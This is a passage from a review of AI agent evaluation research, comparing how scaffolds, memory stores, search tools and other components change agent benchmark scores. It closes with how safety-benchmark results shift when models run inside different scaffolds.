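*When Agents Fail* also reports a case where changing the scaffold reversed which of two models did better. The models were tested on LOCA-Bench, which has 75 tasks that require planning over long inputs. In the Codex scaffold, MiniMax solved 87.0% of the tasks and DeepSeek solved 50.7%. In Pi, MiniMax solved 12.7% and DeepSeek solved 29.0%. The standard error of each gap is at most about 5 points, so chance does not plausibly explain either lead. HAL's tests of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on live websites showed a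 smaller reversal.

*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in four scaffolds on 67 office tasks involving documents in ten languages. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Claude Code but 0.698 in Codex, while GLM-5.1 scored between 0.781 and 0.790 in all four scaffolds. Opus led GLM-5.1 by 0.14 in Claude Code and trailed it by 0.08 in Codex. It also led GPT-5.5 by 0.11 in Claude Code and trailed it by 0.11 in Codex.

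These scores are less reliable than they look because each is the best of up to three runs, which inflates the scores of agents whose results vary a lot. If the best attempt at each task is counted instead, the reversal between Opus and GPT-5.5 barely changes, at 11 points in one direction and 12 in the other. GLM-5.1's steadiness is probably partly luck, since repeated runs of one unchanged agent on 67 tasks can easily differ by more than a point.

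How well a model ranking holds across scaffolds also varies between benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used HAL's results to estimate how closely the model rankings from two scaffolds would agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for Online Mind2Web. The 95% interval for Online Mind2Web runs from 0.00 to 0.58, so agreement there could be anywhere from none to moderate.

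### Ten models in seven scaffolds

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest grid of models and scaffolds, with ten models run in seven scaffolds, once on each of 274 general tasks. The tasks range from repairing software to collecting application documents. Each task has several weighted parts, and an agent earns a part's weight only if that part passes all its checks. An agent that discloses sensitive data or takes another forbidden action scores zero.

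The table gives each model's mean score out of 100 across the seven scaffolds, along with its best and worst scaffolds. The last two columns give the gap in percentage points between the highest and lowest scaffold success rates, first counting a score of at least 80 as success, then counting only full credit.

| Model | Mean | Best scaffold | Worst scaffold | Range, at least 80 | Range, full credit |
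|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7 | OpenClaw, 73.1 | Nanobot, 66.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 67.7 | Goose, 69.9 | Codex, 64.8 | 3.6 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.5 | Goose, 69.6 | Nanobot, 64.2 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.5 | Claude Code, 69.5 | Nanobot, 64.5 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67.3 | OpenCode, 70.3 | Nanobot, 61.8 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1 | Codex, 69.5 | OpenClaw, 64.3 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
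| Kimi-K3 | 66.0 | OpenCode, 69.5 | Claude Code, 60.0 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.8 | Codex, 68.3 | Nanobot, 60.9 | 9.5 | 6.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.2 | Hermes, 59.6 | Nanobot, 52.2 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.8 | OpenCode, 65.1 | Goose, 25.9 | 28.5 | 16.1 |

The models at the top and bottom of the ranking mostly stayed there when the scaffold changed. GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of the seven scaffolds, and Gemma and Qwen took the last two places in six. The other seven models often changed places, but their means are within 2 points of each other. The 95% intervals that Yao and colleagues give for differences between two scaffolds extend about 3.5 points either way. If gaps between models are about as uncertain, chance alone would change the order of these seven models.

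Qwen scored 39 points lower in Goose than in OpenCode, a gap far too large to be chance. Goose has no tool for reading text files, and Qwen repeatedly tried to call one, whereas other models used the shell. Yao and colleagues found this in only 33 of the 261 tasks whose logs they inspected, so it explains only part of the gap. In other tasks, Qwen's reasoning in Goose identified what to do but kept returning to the details, and Qwen never wrote a plan.

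### Why the success threshold changes the picture

In the GAIA experiment, stronger models did not consistently depend less on their scaffolds. In *Harness-Bench*, the same runs lead to different conclusions depending on how success is defined. Yao and colleagues measured a model's sensitivity as the standard deviation of its results across the seven scaffolds. When success means a score of at least 80, the rank correlation between a model's mean score and its sensitivity is −0.73, so stronger models look less sensitive. The correlation is close to zero (+0.16) if success requires full credit.

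A likely reason is that strong models often nearly finish a task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored at least 80 in 57% of its attempts and got full credit in 27%. Good but incomplete attempts made up 29% (calculated before rounding), compared with 16% for Gemma. If a scaffold leads an agent to omit a clause reference from an otherwise correct report, the attempt still passes the lower threshold but loses full credit. Such details decide the outcome in more of a strong model's attempts, so its full-credit rate can vary widely between scaffolds even though its rate at the lower threshold hardly changes.

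With only ten models, neither correlation is precise. Seven of the ten have almost the same mean score, so their order is partly arbitrary. Still, the ranges for GPT-5.6 Sol and both GLM models show that the scaffold can matter to a company that needs complete work, even if it uses a strong model.

### Working out one interaction

For model m and scaffold h, Yao and colleagues calculate the interaction, which they call a residual, as

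I(m, h) = Q(m, h) − Q(m, ·) − Q(·, h) + Q(·, ·).

Q(m, h) is the mean score of model m with scaffold h, Q(m, ·) is the model's average over all scaffolds, Q(·, h) is the scaffold's average over all models, and Q(·, ·) is the average of the whole grid.

Kimi-K3 scored 60.01 in Claude Code and averaged 66.03 over the seven scaffolds. Claude Code averaged 65.89 over the ten models, which is 0.94 points above the grid's average of 64.95. Without an interaction between model and scaffold, Kimi-K3 would have scored 66.03 + 0.94 = 66.97 in Claude Code, so the residual is 60.01 − 66.97, or about −7 points.

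A residual also depends on which other models are in the grid. Qwen's very low score in Goose pulls down Goose's average, which makes every other model look better in Goose than expected. Removing Qwen lowers GLM-5.3-Flash's residual in Goose from +4.62 to +1.92, so much of that apparent good match comes from Qwen's score. Kimi's residual in Claude Code barely changes, from −6.95 to −6.06, so that mismatch does not depend on Qwen.

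### A small average effect that hides a large interaction

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) concluded that scaffolds hardly matter. They built Corral, a framework for testing agents in eight scientific fields, and ran three models in two scaffolds more than 25,000 times. In their statistical analysis, the models' reasoning ability, estimated from separate quiz questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the scaffold accounted for 1.5%.

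The two scaffolds are very similar. One is a ReAct loop in which the model writes its tool calls as ordinary text, and the other uses model providers' structured tool-call format. The result therefore provides little evidence about scaffolds that differ in their tools, memory or time limits.

Ríos-García and colleagues also did not allow the effect of a scaffold to differ from one language model to another in any of the eight statistical models they compared, although the effect did differ. The table gives the average score, in percent, over their 17 sets of complete tasks, with equal weight for each set.

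| | ReAct | Structured tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 | 32 |

GPT-OSS-120B comes last in ReAct and second with structured calls. On one set of tasks, building models of a molecule on a surface, it scored 0% in ReAct and 100% with structured calls. By the same calculation as for the three-by-three grid, the model accounts for 77% of the variance in these six averages, the interaction between model and scaffold for 18%, and the scaffold alone for 5%. Trouble with the text format probably contributed to GPT-OSS-120B's low ReAct scores. Experts who read a sample of the logs marked 100 syntax errors for GPT-4o in ReAct and 20 with structured calls, but they did not examine GPT-OSS-120B.

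### Whether one scaffold can serve every model

Six of the seven scaffolds in *Harness-Bench* came first for at least one model, but never by more than 2.7 points. OpenCode was within 2.7 points of the best scaffold for all ten models. Given the margin of error, the mean scores are compatible with OpenCode being about as good as any other scaffold for each model.

Yao and colleagues tested whether choosing a scaffold for each model gives better results than using one scaffold for all. They divided the tasks into five groups, used four to choose both a single scaffold for all models and a scaffold for each model, and compared the two choices on the fifth. Testing on tasks that weren't used for the choice keeps a lucky score from being mistaken for a good match between model and scaffold.

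Choosing a scaffold separately for each model changed the mean score by between −0.14 and +0.14 points, depending on how the researchers grouped similar tasks. It raised the full-credit rate by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points, or about seven tasks in 274. The full-credit rate rose in all 20 repetitions, but the repetitions regrouped the same attempts, so they are not independent. Matching scaffolds to models seems to slightly help users who need complete work, but not those who accept partial work.

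*When Agents Fail* also favours OpenCode. For each model and benchmark, Zhang and colleagues expressed each scaffold's score as a percentage of the best scaffold's, counting only attempts that ended properly. Across three models and six benchmarks, OpenCode averaged 87%, compared with 77% for Pi, 74% for Codex and 64% for DeepAgents. When the researchers picked a scaffold for each model using the other two models' results, they always picked OpenCode. It was the best choice for two models and 2.7 points below Codex for the third.

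The best scaffold can depend more on the task than on the model. All four models tested on LOCA-Bench did best in Codex, by 15 to 63 points, but on the 45 coding tasks Codex was the worst scaffold for MiniMax and Kimi. Codex has the highest average, but without LOCA-Bench it would fall below DeepAgents into last place.

*EvoX* (2026) uses six models and six scaffolds, including one its developers built, to argue for a single scaffold. The developers' scaffold beat the average of the other five by about 3 points, and it still beat their average when any one model was left out. Beating the average is a lower standard than being the best for each model, since a scaffold can do so and still lose to one or two rivals.

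### Whether training explains the pairings

*Finding the Right Fit* offers mixed evidence that a model has an advantage in its developer's own scaffold, where it may have been trained. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI, but Claude solved five more of the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks with OpenHands than with Claude Code. Codex never gave GPT its highest score and fell 2 to 5 points short of the best alternative.

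None of these gaps is clearly larger than chance. Expecting a native scaffold to come first is also a strict test, since any one of five equally good scaffolds would do so only one time in five. It is fairer to compare the native scaffold with the average of the other four. Claude Code beat that average by 7, 5 and 8 points on the three benchmarks, while Codex ranged from 1 point below it to 2 points above. Claude Code was therefore a good choice for Claude, though not always the best, and Codex was about average for GPT.

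Codex did little better in other experiments. In *Harness-Bench*, it came fifth or sixth of seven scaffolds with all three GPT models on the general tasks, but first with both DeepSeek models. It also came first with two of the three GPT models on a separate set of tasks with images and other media, though there were only 26 of these. In *PolyWorkBench*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.837 in Hermes, a scaffold from another developer, and 0.808 in Codex.

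In *Finding the Right Fit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro had its lowest score in DeepSeek's own scaffold, DeepSeek Harness, on two of the three benchmarks. On the third, it had its highest score there, by a single task.

The pattern differs even between versions of Claude. In *PolyWorkBench*, Opus 4.8 scored 12 points higher in Claude Code than in its next-best scaffold, but Opus 4.7 did equally well in Claude Code and Hermes. One of the Qwen models also did best in Claude Code, by 7 points, so some of Claude Code's success there may come from being a good scaffold in general rather than from a special match with Claude.

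All these experiments used finished models and did not control which scaffolds the models had been trained in. Li and colleagues cite more direct evidence from *Polar* (2026), a system for training models inside existing scaffolds. The same model gained 0.6 points from training in its native scaffold, Qwen Code, and 22.6 points from training in Codex. Training can evidently adapt a model to another company's scaffold. The gain in Qwen Code may have been small because the model already suited that scaffold, or because this training was of little use there.

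A good match can also arise without such training. Kimi repeatedly left out part of the edit command in OpenHands, but avoided the mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, did not make openJiuwen, and nothing in the experiment suggests that Kimi was trained in it.

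## Testing tools, memory, retrieval and code execution one at a time

Switching scaffolds changes many things at once, so Kimi's better results in openJiuwen than in OpenHands could have several causes. To find out what one component contributes, an experimenter can score it on its own, or run an agent with and without it and compare how many tasks the agent completes.

### Scoring a component on its own

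Retrieval has the best-established scores. Suppose a repair changes four files, and a search tool returns five files, including three of those four. Its recall R is 3/4, the share of the needed files that it found. Its precision P is 3/5, the share of its results that were needed. A common way to combine the two is

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R).

This search tool scores 67% with β = 1, which weights recall and precision equally, and 62.5% with β = 0.5, which gives precision more weight. *CodeGrep* (2026) compares five search tools for coding agents using β = 0.5. It also separately tests how many problems a coding agent solves when given search results.

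An evaluator can check whether the agent's tool calls have a valid format and whether it picked the right tool. Evaluators usually test memory by asking the agent questions about conversations from earlier sessions. Code execution has no obvious score of its own, because a command normally runs as written and its value depends on what the agent does with the output.

Scores for individual components are easy to obtain and help locate faults, but they don't show whether the agent needed those components. For example, a search tool gets a perfect score for returning a file that the agent would have opened without it.

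### Memory and search in a phone agent

In *Recall or Recheck?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed two components separately and together. They built simulated phones for ten fictional users, each with more than a year of messages, calendar entries, orders and other records, and set 513 tasks. The memory store contains records up to a certain date, but the phone keeps changing after that, so some old records exist only in memory and some updates only on the phone.

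The agent can always use the apps by tapping, for up to 50 steps. The experimenters gave it a tool that searches the phone's current records, gave it a searchable memory store, or gave it both. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed.

| | Neither | Search only | Memory only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3.9 | 29.2 | 18.1 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.8 | 17.7 | 9.0 | 32.6 |
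| UI-Venus-2-9B | 0.4 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 5.8 |

With Qwen, removing memory from the complete agent lowered the score by 27 points, and removing the search tool instead lowered it by 38. The drop from removing memory depends heavily on the choice of tasks. More than half of them require a record that is no longer on the phone, and Qwen completed none of those without memory.

Wang and colleagues also simulated perfect retrieval by putting the records each task needed straight into the model's input. Qwen's pass rate rose to 79.3%, so imperfect retrieval had lowered it by about 23 points. UI-Venus, a much smaller model, reached only 28.1% with the same change, so most of its failures must have causes that a better memory store would not fix.

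### Whether better memory scores mean more completed tasks

The same experiment compared eight memory stores and found that how much a store retained did not reliably predict how useful it was. Six kept over 90% of the old records that the tasks needed. MemOS kept 98%, but Qwen retrieved only 18% of them while attempting the tasks and completed 36.3% of the tasks. A plain store that finds records by similarity of meaning, with no language model to organise them, reached 56.3%, and the best store, A-MEM, reached 57.5%.

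The share of records retrieved during the attempt is a better but still imperfect guide. LangMem, which merges records into a few long documents, had the highest coverage of the needed records. Yet Qwen completed only 40.4% of tasks with it, perhaps because the relevant record was hard to find among the many others in each retrieved document.

Scores on tests of single facts can also be far higher than scores on tasks, because a task often needs many facts at once. If a search finds each record 90% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all of 12 records only 28% of the time. On tasks that depended on old records, Qwen with the plain store completed 69.6% of those needing at most seven records and 19.6% of those needing at least 12. When the experimenters supplied the records directly, the gap shrank to 13.6 percentage points. The age of the records made little difference.

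In *MemoryArena*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between recalling information and completing tasks. They note that current memory systems score close to the maximum on LoCoMo, a test of recall from long conversations. They set 701 tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones, such as buying a camera and then, in a new session, a lens that fits it. Averaged over five kinds of task, an agent running GPT-5-mini fully solved 16% with its whole history in the input, 12% to 14% with five dedicated memory systems, and 17% to 20% with four systems that search the history.

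Those averages hide a clear benefit on one kind of task. In web searches that add a new condition at each step, the agent solved 6% with the full history and 28% with a simple word-matching search over it. The history averages more than 120,000 tokens, which is more than the model can use well. On the shopping and travel tasks, almost every version scored zero, so the comparison is of little use for judging memory. Most systems score near the top on LoCoMo, so its scores can't predict which of them will help an agent more.

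### Better search results in code repair

In code repair, success is strongly linked to retrieval when the agent has no other way to find files. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) feeds the results of six search methods into Agentless, a fixed sequence of steps that finds the faulty code, generates ten patches and picks one. GPT-4o wrote the patches for SWE-bench Verified in all six cases.

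| Search method | Correct location in top five (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRankEmbed | 54.3 | 26.8 |
| Agentless's own | 71.4 | 36.2 |
| LocAgent | 71.6 | 37.0 |
| RepoMem, semantic memory only | 72.8 | 37.6 |
| RepoMem, episodic memory only | 74.3 | 38.8 |
| RepoMem, both | 76.5 | 40.4 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, and the pipeline solved about half as many problems as the search located. *A^2Agent* (2026) reports the same pattern with smaller models in the same pipeline. This pattern is expected because Agentless works from the locations it receives and cannot go back for a file the search missed.

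An agent that can search for itself depends less on the first search. In *Scrouting* (2026), a small model looks through the code before a coding agent starts work. The small model found 57.5% of the relevant files on the 159 tasks the system later solved and nearly the same share, 55.2%, on the 107 it didn't. The system also chooses between coding agents, and if it sent harder tasks to stronger agents, that would weaken any link between search quality and success.

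In *SHERLOC*, Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) tested the effect more directly by giving extra search results to agents that already had their own search tools. SHERLOC uses a model and four tools to find the faulty lines, then writes a short diagnosis and a suggested fix. The researchers gave this output to five models, each running in both SWE-agent and OpenHands. Pass rates on SWE-bench Verified rose by 4.4 points on average and held steady or improved in eight of the ten combinations of model and agent system. Weaker agents, which were worse at finding the fault themselves, gained more. The agents also used 37% fewer tokens before their first edit, so better retrieval saved work even where it did not raise the pass rate.

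*SHERLOC* reports a higher headline gain of 5.95 points, but that figure uses the better of two versions for each combination, chosen after seeing the results. One version drops the diagnoses that a model judged unreliable. Tamoyan and colleagues also found that one agent solved 75.9% of the tasks whose diagnoses were rated best, compared with 61.6% of all tasks without SHERLOC. Diagnoses are probably better on easy tasks, so that comparison cannot show how much a good diagnosis helps.

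### Removing tools and code execution

Tamoyan and colleagues removed SHERLOC's tools one at a time on 100 tasks. Removing the file viewer caused the largest drop, lowering the F1 score for finding the right files by 7 points. This score measures only one component's performance, and nobody ran a repair agent on the weaker results, so the effect on the number of problems solved is unknown. The loss might make a fixed pipeline solve several fewer problems but barely affect a flexible agent.

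Removing a tool can have no visible effect if another tool can do its job, as with Claude Code's shell and editing tools in Liu and Han's test of Claude Opus 5. Their run without the shell comes closest to removing code execution, since Claude Code usually runs programs through the shell. The result suggests that a strong model can often write a correct repair without running anything. But with only 45 tasks, the test could easily miss a loss of several points, and the result may not extend to work such as data analysis, where the answer comes from running code. Claude Code can also search files through the shell, so removing it changes retrieval too.

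Other studies of code execution changed more than one thing at once. *IssueExec* (2026) finds faulty code by identifying relevant tests and tracing which lines they execute. Replacing Agentless's search step with this method raised its pass rate on 300 problems from 32.0% to 37.7%, a gain of 17 problems. But the two methods differ in more than their use of execution traces, and SHERLOC produced gains of similar size without running any code. A cleaner experiment would block only the agent's ability to run programs and keep its search and editing tools the same.

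### Adding tools, skills and helper agents

Developers more often add components than remove them. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tests how additions affect an agent's performance on tasks it could already do. It arranges 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks, one of office software and one of varied professional work, in 17 sequences of three to six stages. Each stage adds tools, skills (written procedures that an agent can look up) or helper agents that specialise in one kind of object, such as a database table. No stage removes components, so every earlier task remains solvable with those the agent already had.

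In the main test, a fresh agent with no memory of earlier stages attempts both the new tasks and the old ones. Let P(t, i) be its pass rate, at stage t, on the tasks introduced at stage i. Backward transfer compares the last stage, T, with the stage at which each group of tasks first appeared:

BWT = Σ nᵢ[P(T, i) − P(i, i)] / Σ nᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of tasks in group i and the sums leave out the last group. A negative value means that the agent does worse on old tasks once it has more components. Ke and colleagues report a relative version, apparently as a share of the original pass rate. If an agent passed 10 of 20 tasks at first and 8 at the end, the formula gives −10 points, and the relative loss is 20%.

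The largest loss was 34.7%, for Codex running GPT-5 with a growing set of helper agents on the professional tasks. The largest losses from adding tools and skills were 5.3% and 4.0%, respectively. The 34.7% must be a share of the agent's earlier successes rather than percentage points, because the agent passed only about 4% of the tasks with the full set of helpers. With at most 104 test tasks, that is a loss of one or two tasks per run. The result suggests that extra helpers can do harm, but it is weak evidence of how much.

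Ke and colleagues looked at which helpers the agent called on the office tasks. When the agent failed a task it had solved before, it had usually stopped calling helpers that contributed to the earlier success, rather than calling irrelevant new ones. Even when it called every helper a task required, it failed in 78% to 86% of attempts. Of two multi-agent systems with memory, the one that was worse at picking helpers completed more tasks (18.2% versus 14.2%).

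More tools did not lower scores overall. On 454 office tasks, a ReAct agent passed 26.0% when it had only the tools listed as necessary for each task and 30.2% when it had the full catalogue for that stage. Tools outside the official list evidently helped, though token use almost tripled. Adding skills made no difference, at 18.9% with either set. The GPT-5 agents opened almost none of the skills, so this result doesn't measure how useful the skills are. In Codex, GPT-5.5 opened 82% of them.

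Ke and colleagues also added memory, and how much it helped depended on whether the set of tools or the set of skills was growing. With growing tools, the best method, MemToolAgent, raised the pass rate on office tasks from 30.2% to 38.6% but lowered it on professional tasks from 12.2% to 10.1%. With growing skills, it did about as well as no memory in the main results, but its pass rate was just 4.4% in a separate test in the appendix. These two skills results conflict, though neither shows the 8-point gain seen on office tasks with growing tools.

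### Sharing the credit between components

Suppose an agent solves 30% of its tasks with neither memory nor code execution, 34% with memory alone, 50% with code execution alone and 60% with both. Removing memory from the complete agent lowers the score by 10 points, and removing code execution lowers it by 26. These add up to 36 points, but the two components together raised the score by only 30. Adding memory to the bare agent raises the score by 4 points, and adding code execution raises it by 20, for a total of 24. The totals differ because memory adds 6 more points when the agent can also run code, perhaps because the agent can then store the results. Both removal figures include this joint benefit, so their sum counts it twice, while neither addition figure includes it.

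Components that can replace each other cause the opposite error. If an agent could edit files with either its shell or its editing tools, removing only one would not lower its score, but removing both would reduce it almost to zero. Removing them one at a time would suggest that neither is useful.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the components' total effect among them so that their shares sum to it exactly. Each component's share is the average of what it adds over every possible order of adding the components.

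| Order | Memory adds | Code execution adds |
|---|---|---|
| Memory first | 34 − 30 = 4 | 60 − 34 = 26 |
| Code execution first | 60 − 50 = 10 | 50 − 30 = 20 |
| Average | 7 | 23 |

Memory gets 7 points and code execution 23, which add up to the 30 points gained. For a set N of n components, the credit of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of components that excludes i, v(S) is the pass rate with the components in S, and |S| is their number. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the components in S come before i.

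The phone experiment tested all four combinations, so the same calculation works there. With Qwen, memory accounts for 20.65 points of the 52.4-point gain and the search tool for the other 31.75. Measuring only the drop from removing each one would have given 27.1 and 38.2. The joint benefit is 12.9 points, too large to be chance with 513 tasks, and it comes mostly from tasks that need both an old record and a recent one.

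Splitting the joint benefit equally is a rule for sharing credit and doesn't measure what each component did. A developer deciding whether to drop memory from the complete agent in the illustration needs to know that the agent would lose 10 points, rather than that memory is credited with 7. Shapley values are more useful for summarising many components at once, but they require testing every combination, which means 4 combinations for two components, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten.

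*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components with Llama 3.1 8B on 100 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one article. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. Tool use got by far the most credit, at 0.177, and planning got −0.029. Part of the credit for tool use is an artefact, because the instruction for submitting an answer belonged to the tool component, so agents without tools had no proper way to submit one. Liu acknowledges this problem.

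Liu also reports that some components hurt in one combination and help in another. In a single run, structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.068 when added to tools alone but raised it by 0.094 when planning and reflection were also present. Removal tests could mislead a developer if such reversals were real. However, the combination that seemed to benefit scored 0.254 in that run and averaged 0.170 over ten runs, the lowest of the eleven averages listed. Random variation may explain most of the reversal, so the phone experiment is better evidence that components depend on each other.

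*llmSHAP* (2025) explains for single prompts that some guarantees of the Shapley value can also fail if each comparison uses a fresh model output, because outputs vary randomly and the same combination then has several scores. Reusing one score per combination makes the credits add up again, but they are still noisy. By the rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, memory's 7 points in the illustration would have a standard error of 3.5 to 5 points if the agent had attempted 100 tasks once in each combination.

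### CapaBench and the credit for modules

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced CapaBench in *Who's the MVP?* and describe it as the first use of Shapley values to evaluate language-model agents. Their agent has four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, and each can run on a different model. All four start on Llama 3 8B. They then substitute a stronger model in every possible set of modules, which gives 16 combinations including the original, and calculate how much each replacement contributes.

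Which module benefits most from a stronger model depends on the task. Replacing Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every module raised the pass rate on operating-system tasks from 1% to 61%. The reasoning module accounted for 46 of those 60 percentage points and the action module for 7. On formal proofs, the same change raised the pass rate from 5% to 85%, and the action module accounted for 66 points and the reasoning module for 6.

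CapaBench is closer to a comparison of models in different roles than to a removal study, because no module is ever absent. Its credits therefore don't measure what a planning or reflection module is worth. A low value for reflection means only that Claude improved that module little over Llama.

Yang and colleagues used the credits to choose a model for each module. These mixtures beat the best single model on four of seven kinds of task and matched it on two. On the seventh, mathematics, the mixture solved 83.8% of problems, while Qwen 2.5 32B used for all four modules solved 86.6%. A credit is an average over many combinations, so choosing the model with the highest credit for each module does not guarantee the best combination.

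They also repeated the robot-control test with GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Llama as the starting model, and the size of the credits changed. For reasoning, 92% of model pairs kept the same order, but for reflection only 58% did, not far above the 50% expected from two unrelated rankings.

*SkillShapley* (2026) later applied the method to smaller parts, the individual steps of written skills. It ranked the steps in several ways, including by Shapley value and by the effect of removing each step alone, and then removed the highest-ranked steps first. Performance fell fastest with the Shapley ranking. The comparison covers only three tasks, but unlike CapaBench, it tests the ranking against actual removals.

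### What a common measure of components would need

To compare two memory systems, or memory with code execution, an evaluator has to keep the tasks, the model and the budget the same. The phone experiment shows how much the tasks and the model matter. The table gives the Shapley credits, in percentage points, calculated from the experiment's results.

| | Memory | Search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, all tasks | 20.7 | 31.8 |
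| Gemini 3.7 Flash, all tasks | 11.1 | 19.8 |
| UI-Venus-2-9B, all tasks | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, tasks that need only deleted records | 40.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, tasks that need only current records | 6.0 | 58.1 |

The same memory store raises one model's score by 21 points and another's by 1.5. With Qwen, it helps more than the search tool on one group of tasks and a tenth as much on another. The environment also affects scores. Using UniACE's saved web pages raised one model's search score by 34.5 points with the scaffold unchanged.

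The budget can affect the results because components use tokens and time. On the office tasks, MemToolAgent did better than the agent without memory but used almost twice as many tokens, and Ke and colleagues did not test the agent without memory at that higher token count. In *MemoryArena*, GPT-5-mini took an average of 74 seconds per subtask with its full history and 99 to 133 seconds with the dedicated memory systems. Under a strict time limit, a memory system that otherwise helps could lower the score.

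Evaluators also need to agree on what counts as the component and what replaces it when it is removed. In Liu's experiment, memory is a 302-character instruction to keep track of facts, and it got slightly negative credit. In the phone experiment, memory is a searchable store of thousands of records. The two results don't contradict each other, because the experiments tested different things under the same name. Similarly, how to interpret the removal of a search tool depends on whether the agent can still open every file.

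A component's credit applies only to the scaffold used to measure it. In the illustration, memory adds 4 points to an agent that cannot run code and 10 to one that can. Its Shapley credit of 7 is correct for the four combinations taken together, but neither agent gains 7 points from memory. A separate memory store might add nothing to another scaffold that summarises its own history, and a developer can find out only by testing it there.

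## Safety and rule-following tests repeated inside scaffolds

Developers have to measure a component again in each new scaffold, and they may have to retest a model's safety too. Most safety tests use a model without a scaffold, but in practice the model often runs in one. If the safety score changes in the scaffold, the model may be behaving differently, the scaffold may have hidden something the model needed, or the scorer may be treating the same behaviour differently.

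### Four ways of asking the same questions

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six frontier models on 2,617 questions from four safety benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. TruthfulQA asks factual questions that invite common misconceptions. BBQ asks about short passages that mention people from different social groups. Half of the passages don't contain the answer, so the right choice is "unknown" rather than a guess based on a stereotype. The third measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. The fourth benchmark mixes harmful requests, which the model should refuse, with harmless ones that only sound harmful, which it should answer.

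Each model answered the questions in four set-ups. The first was a direct call with no scaffold, and the second was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a notepad and a text search over the question. In the third, a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first copy could revise it once. The fourth, map-reduce, split the question into parts, answered them in separate calls and combined the results. The four set-ups produced 62,808 answers, of which Gringras analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had responded in place of Gemini 3 Pro.

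The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when called directly, 75.1% in ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% in map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 2 percentage points as negligible, and both ReAct and the critic stayed within that limit. But the ReAct result provides little evidence about agents, because this scaffold calls the model again only after a tool call, and only about a quarter of the recorded runs contain one. The other runs were single calls with a longer prompt.

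### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Suppose a BBQ passage mentions Robert and Margaret, and the question is which of them is bad with computers, which can't be determined from the passage. The options are Robert, Margaret and "not answerable". In map-reduce, the model first breaks the question into smaller ones, such as what the passage implies about each person. Separate calls, known as workers, answer these. Each worker is shown only its own question, so none of them is shown "not answerable" as an option. A final call receives the original question, the options and the workers' answers, and picks an option. If a worker names Margaret, the final call may choose her too.

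Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found option labels in half of the inputs to the splitting step but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. Scores fell most on two of the multiple-choice benchmarks, by 19 points on TruthfulQA and about 8 on BBQ. They rose by 8 points on the benchmark of harmful and harmless requests, which has no answer options. When a BBQ passage did not contain the answer, DeepSeek V3.2 made a biased choice 2.7% of the time when prompted directly and 28.9% of the time in map-reduce.

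To test the explanation, Gringras repeated 100 TruthfulQA and 100 BBQ questions with the options added to every worker's input. The table gives the number of safe answers out of 200.

| | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
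| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Together, the five models gave 173 fewer safe answers in map-reduce than when prompted directly, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, or 60%. The missing options therefore seem to explain most of the loss on these two benchmarks. The remaining 70 answers, a gap of 7 percentage points, must have another cause. It is uncertain whether the full 60% came from restoring the options, because the new prompt also told the workers to take them into account, and that instruction may have helped by itself.

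Two smaller tests support the explanation. LangChain, a widely used agent framework, has its own version of map-reduce, in which the workers see the original question. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, accuracy fell by 4 points in LangChain's version and by 28 in Gringras's. When Gringras asked models to reason at greater length, with the question left whole, scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points, so longer reasoning alone does not cause the loss.

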